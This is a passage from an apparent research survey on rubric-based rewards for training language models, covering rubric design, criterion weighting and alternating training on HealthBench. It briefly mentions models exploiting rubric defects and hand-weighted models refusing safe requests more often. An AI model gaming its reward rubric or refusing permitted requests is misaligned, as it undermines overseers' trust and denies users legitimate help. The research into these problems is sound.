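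Other researchers fix the rubrics before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects that a model could exploit. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares alternative rubrics using synthetic pairs of answers. It relies on a language model to judge which answer is better, and warns that this may fail for answers the model can't verify, such as complex code.

Weights are hard to choose even when the criteria are good. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of fitting them, their models generally refused safe requests more often, though some were also safer. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. This avoids choosing weights but hides how the grader balanced the criteria.

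In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a model on one group of criteria at a time, rather than on a fixed sum, and choose the next group according to the model's performance. On HealthBench, this did better than weighted sums for models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The method still involves trade-offs between criteria, which depend on how long the model trains on each group and how performance is measured when choosing the next one.
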